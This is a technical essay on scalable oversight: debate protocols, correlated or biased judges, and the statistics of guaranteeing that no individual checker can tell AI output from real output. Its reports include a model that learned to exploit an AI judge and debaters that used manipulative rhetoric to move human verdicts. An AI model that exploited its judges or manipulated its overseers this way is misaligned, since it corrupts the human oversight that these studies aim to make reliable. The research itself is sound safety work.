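In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues consider plans to have AI agents do the research needed to make later AI systems safe. They argue that such research could look convincing but be badly wrong, even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. They expect training on human approval to remove the mistakes that reviewers notice, leaving mostly those they overlook.

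A made-up example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose a model makes two kinds of mistake equally often, and reviewers catch 90% of one kind and 20% of the other. If training eliminates every mistake they catch, then for every 100 mistakes of each kind, 10 of the first and 80 of the second remain. Reviewers catch 55% of the original mistakes but will catch only about 28% of the remaining ones, although their ability hasn't changed. A catch rate measured before training would therefore be too high for the trained model.

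Experiments with AI judges show a similar effect. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a 2026 study of training on AI feedback, researchers trained a single model to score highly with an AI judge on mathematics problems. The model learned to exploit the judge, which was often easier than solving the problem. Training two models to debate each other reduced this exploitation. So an opponent can counteract the pressure to exploit a judge's weaknesses, at least on problems whose answers researchers can check.

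Bowkis and colleagues also object that current methods, including debate, assume that one person can judge each small step clearly and correctly. They expect experts to disagree on questions such as how relevant an experiment is to the safety of a future system, even after the debaters have broken the problem down. This objection applies fully to protocols with a fixed oracle. The random oracle allows for disagreement, but it uses how often raters in the pool give each answer as the standard for claims, so it cannot represent a majority that is wrong.

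### Prover-estimator debate

The 2023 protocol requires the proposer to work through the whole argument in detail. Earlier protocols avoided this by repeatedly splitting a claim into smaller ones and following just one of them. However, a dishonest debater could split a false claim into many parts so that one part had to be false, but neither debater could find out which. The honest opponent would then detect that the argument was flawed and still lose.

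*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem. One model, the prover, splits a claim into q parts. Another, the estimator, estimates the probability that each part is true. The prover then picks a part whose probability it considers too high or too low, and earns a reward only if it is right about the direction of the error. If one part in ten is false and nobody can tell which, the estimator can give each part a 90% chance of being true. The prover then has little to gain, because it will probably pick a true part, for which the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points.

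The proof relies on outcome indistinguishability, described at the start, with the prover as the distinguisher. To achieve it, the estimator needs more computation than the prover, by a factor that grows exponentially with q, so q has to be small.

In the last round, the prover's reward is

(+1, 0 or −1) × (human answer − estimator's probability)

where the prover chooses +1 to claim that the probability is too low and −1 to claim that it is too high. The human answer comes from a fixed oracle that returns 0 or 1 and is correct by definition. If a randomly chosen rater answered instead, the expected reward would depend only on the share of the pool that says yes, and the estimator's safest choice would be to state that share. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it uses the fixed oracle to define which answers are correct throughout the argument.

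The protocol handles one kind of uncertainty well by guaranteeing that an honest prover can win only if the argument is *ρ-stable*. This means that if each part's answer is wrong with probability at most δ, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρδ, even if errors in different parts are correlated. Suppose two thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that a majority do. Reversing a random quarter of the favourable studies would produce a tie, so an error rate of 1/4 per study can overturn the claim with certainty, and ρ is 4. The 2026 version of the theorem corrects a mistake in how an earlier version defined stability.

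Stability protects a conclusion from small errors in its parts, but not from a false answer that people confidently give in the last round. The guarantee is also an average over questions, so suitable training rewards a prover for being right on most of them but allows for mistakes on the rest. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues leave systematic errors in human judgement to future work. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), which proposes a newer protocol, again models human judgement as a fixed function from questions to yes-or-no answers.

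### Judges who share an error

The random oracle assumes that raters' answers are independent, but a rumour, a common misconception or an ambiguous phrase can push many of them the same way. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, gives a formula for the effect of such correlation. If each of n judges errs with probability e, and the errors of any two judges have correlation c, the variance of the share of judges who err is

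e(1 − e)/n × [1 + (n − 1)c]

With independent judges, c is 0 and the variance approaches zero as n grows. When c is positive, the variance never falls below c × e(1 − e), so even an unlimited number of judges is worth only 1/c independent ones. In the study's tests, the judges shared most of their mistakes. The best of ten three-judge panels was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge.

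The same formula applies to the share of raters who answer 1. If 75% of answers are 1 on average and the correlation between raters' answers is only 0.01, the share among 19.9 million answers would have a standard deviation of about 4.3 percentage points, 26 times the protocol's tolerance. If the share were roughly normally distributed, an honest proposer who claimed 75% would pass the check only about 3% of the time. The proposer could do better only by predicting the influence common to the raters.

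Rhetoric is one such influence, and the debaters control it. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues had 369 people each read one debate about a detective story and name the culprit. Two language models argued for different suspects. In most debates, one side used a manipulative style, relying on jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or the repetition of an early impression. This moved verdicts towards the manipulative side by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), averaged over debates where that side was right and debates where it was wrong.

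The researchers kept only manipulations that changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges and moved none of them the other way. Ordinary rhetoric might therefore have a smaller effect, but a debater trained to win would also select whatever works. The estimates for the four styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was statistically significant by itself. Each person judged only one debate, so the result describes only the pool of judges as a whole.

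A shift of this size can have a much larger effect on a panel's majority vote. Suppose each judge independently picks the right suspect 55% of the time, and manipulation by the wrong side lowers this to 46.4%. The majority of 101 judges would then be right 23% of the time instead of 84%. Adding judges makes the majority less likely to be right once the typical judge is wrong more often than right.

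Panels can help when people's errors differ. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people on unfamiliar scientific topics, such as whether scientists have made mirror-image versions of biological molecules. They arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two AI models raised individual accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When several people read the debate and voted, the group's accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%, or from 45.8% to 65.3% with votes weighted by confidence. Discussing the debate afterwards didn't improve on what people had concluded separately.

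Carro and colleagues also report a theoretical argument by Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries might reduce this risk. Experiments with AI judges gave this idea some support. When all the judges were copies of one model and the researchers instructed most of them to hold a false belief, voting preserved the majority's error, and increasing the panel from three judges to seven didn't significantly improve accuracy. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3% when the judges were a mixture of models with different assigned backgrounds, but not when they were copies of one model. The researchers varied the models and backgrounds together, so we can't tell which helped. They also chose in advance which statements the debaters would defend, so the experiment doesn't show how a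 diverse jury would fare against debaters who could look for questions that all its members get wrong.

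## What a guarantee for every individual checker would require

Debate protocols evaluate claims by how often a pool of raters gives each answer. But a guarantee for an individual auditor has to cover how that auditor judges, so the class of tests must contain a separate test for each person the guarantee covers.

### One test for each person

Let R be the set of people covered. Person r's test is D_r(x; c), where x is what she examines and c stands for her own slips on that occasion. The guarantee is that for every r in R,

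|Pr[D_r(x; c) = 1 | x from P] − Pr[D_r(x; c) = 1 | x from Q]| ≤ ε

A guarantee for every individual checker extends the every-rater guarantee from a tested pool of raters to everyone who might check. For each checker, the probabilities are averaged over samples and over her own errors, but not over different checkers.

Naming a rater isn't enough to define a test, so D_r has to mean "this person under these conditions". An auditor with one report and ten minutes is a different test from the same auditor with fifty reports and a week. *Identity from the Outside* (Brunet, 2026) discusses AI imitations of particular people and scores each imitation as one minus a judge's advantage under a fixed protocol. The protocol specifies whether the judge sees one system or a matched pair, whether she knows the person imitated, how many questions she may ask and what she has to decide. Brunet treats a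 stranger, a colleague and a spouse as different instruments. He also separates calendar time from the number of exchanges, because ten exchanges over six months may expose different faults from ten thousand in a week.

Several weaker targets are easier to reach:

| Target | Condition | Who may still notice |
|---|---|---|
| Every person | Nobody's advantage is above ε | Nobody, beyond ε |
| All but a small share | At most a share s of people have an advantage above ε | Up to a share s, identity unknown |
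| Every group in a list | Each group's mean signed advantage is between −ε and ε | Anyone whose advantage the rest of the group cancels or dilutes |
| Every member of a fixed panel | No panel member's advantage is above ε | Anyone outside the panel |

Computer scientists who study fairness use lists of groups in a similar way, but they group the people an algorithm makes predictions about. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (Dwork, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes *multiaccuracy*, which requires predictions to be right on average in every listed group, even when groups overlap. The number of labelled examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. For raters, a longer list of smaller groups comes closer to the per-person guarantee, and reaches it when every group has one member.

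### The cost in labels

A rater who labels n samples from each source gives two observed rates of 1s, and the difference between them estimates her signed advantage. Its standard error is at most √(1/(2n)). A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so for a margin of 0.10

n = 1.96² / (2 × 0.10²) ≈ 192

labels per source, or 384 in all. At two minutes a text, that is almost 13 hours of reading. The expert readers of AI-written articles described earlier each judged 150 articles of each kind, which leaves a margin of up to 0.11 on their overall scores and 0.25 on any one batch.

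A margin of error of 0.10 isn't enough to show that a rater's advantage is below 0.10, because an estimate of 0.04 would still allow a true value of 0.14. A rater with no advantage needs to give about 540 labels per source to have a 90% chance of passing a standard test for "below 0.10".

The pooled figure requires far fewer labels. If 1,000 raters each label one sample from each source, their mean signed advantage is known to within about 0.044. But those 2,000 labels provide almost no information about any one rater. A rater who answers 1 on P and 0 on Q may be a perfect distinguisher or may be tossing coins, which would produce the same two answers a quarter of the time.

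Doubling the labels gives information about the spread of advantages across raters. Each rater gives two labels per source, which are arranged in two pairs, each with one answer on P and one on Q. The Q answer is subtracted from the P answer in each pair, and the two differences are multiplied. If a rater's answers are independent, the expected product is a_r², the square of her signed advantage, so opposite signs no longer cancel. If nobody has an advantage, the mean over 1,000 raters has a margin of about 0.031. A measured mean of zero would then limit the true mean of a_r² to about 0.031. An advantage of at least 0.5 has a square of at least 0.25, so at most about 12% of raters could have one that large. This supports a claim about all but a small share of raters, but it doesn't identify the exceptions.

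Testing many people separately also produces false alarms. If 1,000 raters with no advantage each gave 192 labels per source, about 50 of them would have intervals that exclude zero, and the largest estimate would typically be about 0.17 in size. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of raters. For 95% confidence that all 1,000 intervals are correct, each needs a confidence level of 99.995%, which raises the multiplier from 1.96 to about 4.06. The cost of a 0.10 margin for everyone is then:

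| Raters tested | Labels per source from each rater | Total labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 192 | 384 |
| 10 | 394 | about 7,900 |
| 100 | 606 | about 121,000 |
| 1,000 | 822 | about 1.6 million |

Each tenfold increase in the number of raters adds only about 210 labels per source for each rater, but every rater must be tested on their own labels. If the aim is only to find people who can tell the sources apart, it takes fewer labels to have everyone label 192 samples per source and then use fresh samples to retest the 50 or so who stand out. The first round would miss a rater with a true advantage of 0.2 only about 2.5% of the time.

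### When none of the checkers notices

A fixed panel supports conclusions about other people only if its members are a random sample of them. If a share s of the population would notice a difference, the probability that none of n random checkers notices is (1 − s)^n. This probability falls to 5% when s is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend this 3/n rule for n above 30 in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, which addresses surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication.

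So if none of 300 random checkers notices anything, up to 1% of the population might still notice something. For a product with ten million users, that is 100,000 people. For small groups, the exact formula gives a slightly lower limit than 3/n, but the limit is still high. If none of the eight surgeons in the study mentioned earlier could recognise AI-written personal statements, up to 31% of all surgeons still might.

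The rule assumes that a capable checker always notices. Suppose 300 people each make 20 forced choices, and a score of 18 or more counts as noticing. If everyone is guessing, there is about a 6% chance that somebody reaches 18. A person who is right 90% of the time reaches 18 with probability 0.68, and one who is right 75% of the time does so with probability 0.09. If nobody reaches 18, up to about 1.5% of the population could still have 90% accuracy, and up to 11% could have 75%. The rule also doesn't cover people who decide to check because they already suspect something, since they are not a random sample.

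### Correcting a predictor until no test separates the sources

When the tests are programs, a developer can also remove the differences they find. Dwork and colleagues show how to build a predictor that satisfies outcome indistinguishability for any listed class, so that no test in it can tell simulated outcomes from real ones with an advantage above ε:

1. Start by predicting 50% for every individual.
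2. For every test, measure the signed advantage Δ, which is its rate of 1s on real outcomes minus its rate on simulated ones.
3. If every Δ is between −ε and ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, pick a test A outside that range. For each individual i, work out A(i, 1) − A(i, 0), the test's answer when the outcome is 1 minus its answer when the outcome is 0. Multiply this by Δ/2, add it to the prediction for i, and keep the result between 0 and 1. Then return to step 2.

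For example, suppose 40% of patients smoke, 30% of smokers survive, and A answers 1 only for a smoker who survives. With every prediction at 50%, A answers 1 on 12% of real cases and 20% of simulated ones, so Δ is −0.08. The first correction lowers the prediction for smokers by 0.04, to 46%, and changes nobody else's. After three corrections, the prediction for smokers is about 40% and |Δ| is 0.041. If ε = 0.05, the procedure stops there, although the prediction is still about ten points too high.

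To prove that the procedure always stops, Dwork and colleagues track the mean squared error between the predictions and the true probabilities. The signed advantage Δ is the average of (true probability − prediction) × (A(i, 1) − A(i, 0)). Substituting this into the error shows that each correction lowers it by at least Δ² − Δ²/4, which is more than ¾ε². The error starts at ¼ or less and can't fall below zero, so there can be at most 1/(3ε²) corrections, or 33 when ε = 0.1.

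The same argument limits the size of the predictor. If each test is a circuit of at most s logic gates, each correction adds two copies of one test and a little arithmetic, so the finished predictor's size is at most a constant times s/ε². This bound doesn't grow with the number of tests, because the predictor includes only the tests that triggered corrections. When ε = 0.1, at most 33 corrections occur, whether the class has a hundred tests or a trillion.

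The same set of real outcomes can be used for every test, and the number of labelled examples needed is proportional to the logarithm of the number of tests in the class, so moving from a thousand tests to a million roughly doubles it. For very rich or infinite classes, Hu and colleagues replace the logarithm with the *fat-shattering dimension*, a measure of how many different patterns the tests can pick out. They also prove a matching lower bound, so a better algorithm couldn't avoid needing this many examples.

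The size bound applies to tests that see only the file, the outcome and perhaps the prediction. If each test may also query the predictor q times about other individuals, the bound rises to s × q^O(1/ε²), because every query requires another copy of the current predictor. With ten queries and ε = 0.1, the bound exceeds 10⁴³ × s. Dwork and colleagues give evidence, under a standard assumption that a counting problem is hard, that some growth of this kind is unavoidable when an auditor can question a system instead of only reading its outputs.

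A predictor of the right size may exist even if nobody can find it. In their analysis of prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a notion of indistinguishability nearly equivalent to this one, but they design a different algorithm to achieve it. They use the algorithm to prove that suitable estimates exist. Nobody could run it, because each step requires the true answers, which would take an exponential amount of computation to find.

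### When the tests are people

If a doctor on the medical board replaced one of the programs, the developer couldn't copy her into the predictor. Each correction based on her judgement would therefore require asking her about every new patient twice, once with the file marked "survived" and once with it marked "died". If she triggered all 33 corrections, and her answers changed between them, she could have to answer 66 times for a single prediction.

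A developer could train a model to imitate her and use it in her place, but the guarantee would then apply to the imitation. Her own advantage could be as high as ε plus the rates at which she and the imitation disagree on real and on simulated cases. If the imitation matches 90% of her answers on both kinds of case, a bound of 0.01 for the imitation becomes 0.21 for her. Her own inconsistency may make higher agreement impossible. If she has a flip rate of 0.2, even an imitation that always gives her settled answer matches her only 80% of the time.

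If her slips are independent of one another and of the earlier corrections, a correction based on single noisy answers still lowers the expected squared error by at least ¾Δ². But the slips make differences harder to detect. To estimate the advantage of her settled answers to within 0.10 at a flip rate of 0.2, the developer must estimate the advantage of her noisy answers to within 0.06, which takes about 530 labels per source instead of 192. At a flip rate of 0.45, it takes about 19,000.

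People also change, so the class has to include their later states. The Czech readers who received feedback became better at recognising AI text within 17 pairs, so a reader before and after feedback counts as two tests. Collecting 192 labels per source to measure either one gives her more practice, which may change how she judges again. Discussion adds more tests, because people who compare notes can combine clues that none of them would have used alone. A panel of 20 people has more than a million possible subgroups, far too many to convene, whereas a computer can run a million programs on the same data.

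What a checker can detect also depends on the tools available. In *Pseudointelligence*, Murty, Paradise and Sharma (2023) give the example of a coin toss that is fair enough for a friend who only watches, but not for one with sensors and a computer that can predict how the coin will land. They conclude that claims about a model's abilities are meaningful only relative to a stated class of evaluators. Similarly, a reader with a good AI-text detector is a different checker from the same reader without one.

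Dwork and colleagues offer a partial solution for checkers who change over time. If people obtain richer information about the individuals, the developer can add it to the files, add new tests that use it, and resume the corrections from the existing predictor. By the same squared-error argument, new tests can force only a limited number of substantial corrections. But the checker has an advantage until the developer makes the correction, which requires learning what she has started to notice.

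### Whether a fixed class can contain real people

A guarantee might be able to cover every individual checker because a person can read only a limited amount in an hour-long session and gives a short answer. If a computer could simulate her judgement at all, some circuit of bounded size, with random bits to reproduce her slips, would accept every input with the same probability as she does. A guarantee for every circuit of that size would therefore cover her, even if nobody knew how she thinks. It would still cover her after practice or feedback, and it would cover a panel of several people if the size allowed for all of them. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, similarly suggest modelling an expert's limited reasoning with the class of all functions that circuits of limited complexity can compute.

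The O(s/ε²) bound supports this view because a class defined by size contains an enormous number of tests. Dwork and Tankala (2025) go further in *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability*, showing that for any pattern of yes-or-no outcomes, a simulator of some size s can fool tests as large as s¹⁰⁰, limiting their advantage to at most 0.1. However, s depends on the pattern, and the paper's illustrative upper limit on s is n raised to the power 10³⁰⁰, where n is the input length in bits. If s is fixed in advance, lower bounds in earlier work show that a simulator must sometimes be larger than the tests it fools. A developer who models a person as a very large circuit may therefore need an even larger predictor.

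Even if they accept that such a circuit exists, opponents of a fixed class can object that nobody could verify the guarantee. Describing a test with only a million gates takes about 44 million bits (for each gate, 4 for its type and 20 for each of its two inputs), so there are up to about 2 to the power 44 million such tests. By the standard calculation, estimating every test's rate of 1s to within 0.1 requires about 1.5 billion labelled samples from each source, and no computer could try all the tests. Researchers instead search for a test that tells the sources apart. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026), for example, uses the class of probabilistic classifiers trained on held-out data. If such a search finds nothing, a better classifier or an unusual person may still tell the sources apart.

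A mathematical proof can cover every checker in a class without testing them one by one. Cao and Vempala's theorem on next-token prediction does this for all recurrent networks of limited size. If a developer can prove such a bound for the system actually in use, the number of checkers in the class is no obstacle. The developer would still need to know whether the size limit is high enough to cover a person.

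A study of X-rays by Alur and colleagues shows how easily a listed class can leave people out. It compared radiologists with eight leading algorithms for detecting a collapsed lung. On 148 of 500 X-rays, all eight algorithms reported a collapse, so none could separate the true cases from the false ones. Three radiologists had advantages of about 0.27, 0.20 and 0.12 on those 148 images. They saw only the X-rays, so they were using a rule that none of the algorithms used. But the rates imply that only 42 of the 148 patients had no collapse, and the third radiologist's result could be due to chance. The correct answers also came from a majority vote of five other radiologists, who may share the habits of the three being tested.

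Even a much larger class can fail to capture information in people's judgements. In a second experiment, Alur and colleagues asked people to judge from a photograph whether a group had solved an escape-room puzzle. The class consisted of all decision trees up to five levels deep that used 33 features of the photograph, such as the number of people. A predictor corrected against this infinite class was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best group of participants. But the participants' judgements contained information that the predictor lacked, whether they had seen 0, 4, 8 or 12 labelled examples beforehand. The trees used only the 33 features, so this doesn't show that people's judgements would add information beyond a class of tests with access to the full image.

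A class of tests defined by size can cover people with some kinds of extra information but not others. A friend of the person an AI system imitates may know his habits and history, but a large enough circuit can have those facts built in, so the class can cover the friend. A doctor who has examined a patient knows something that isn't in the patient's file, and no test that reads only the file can reproduce her judgement, whatever the test's size.

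Alur and colleagues also consider doctors who follow an algorithm's advice for some patients and ignore it for others. One doctor might ignore it for patients with high blood pressure, and another for everyone aged 65 or over. If doctors can choose in any way, only the true probabilities serve every doctor, and no realistic amount of data is enough to learn them. If every doctor's choice follows a simple rule based on the patient's recorded characteristics, one predictor can be close to the best available for all of them. A developer could make a similar promise to checkers who judge by simple rules, but would need evidence that real checkers judge that way. Murty and colleagues acknowledge that in their framework, too, the people who use a model in practice may not belong to the class of evaluators.
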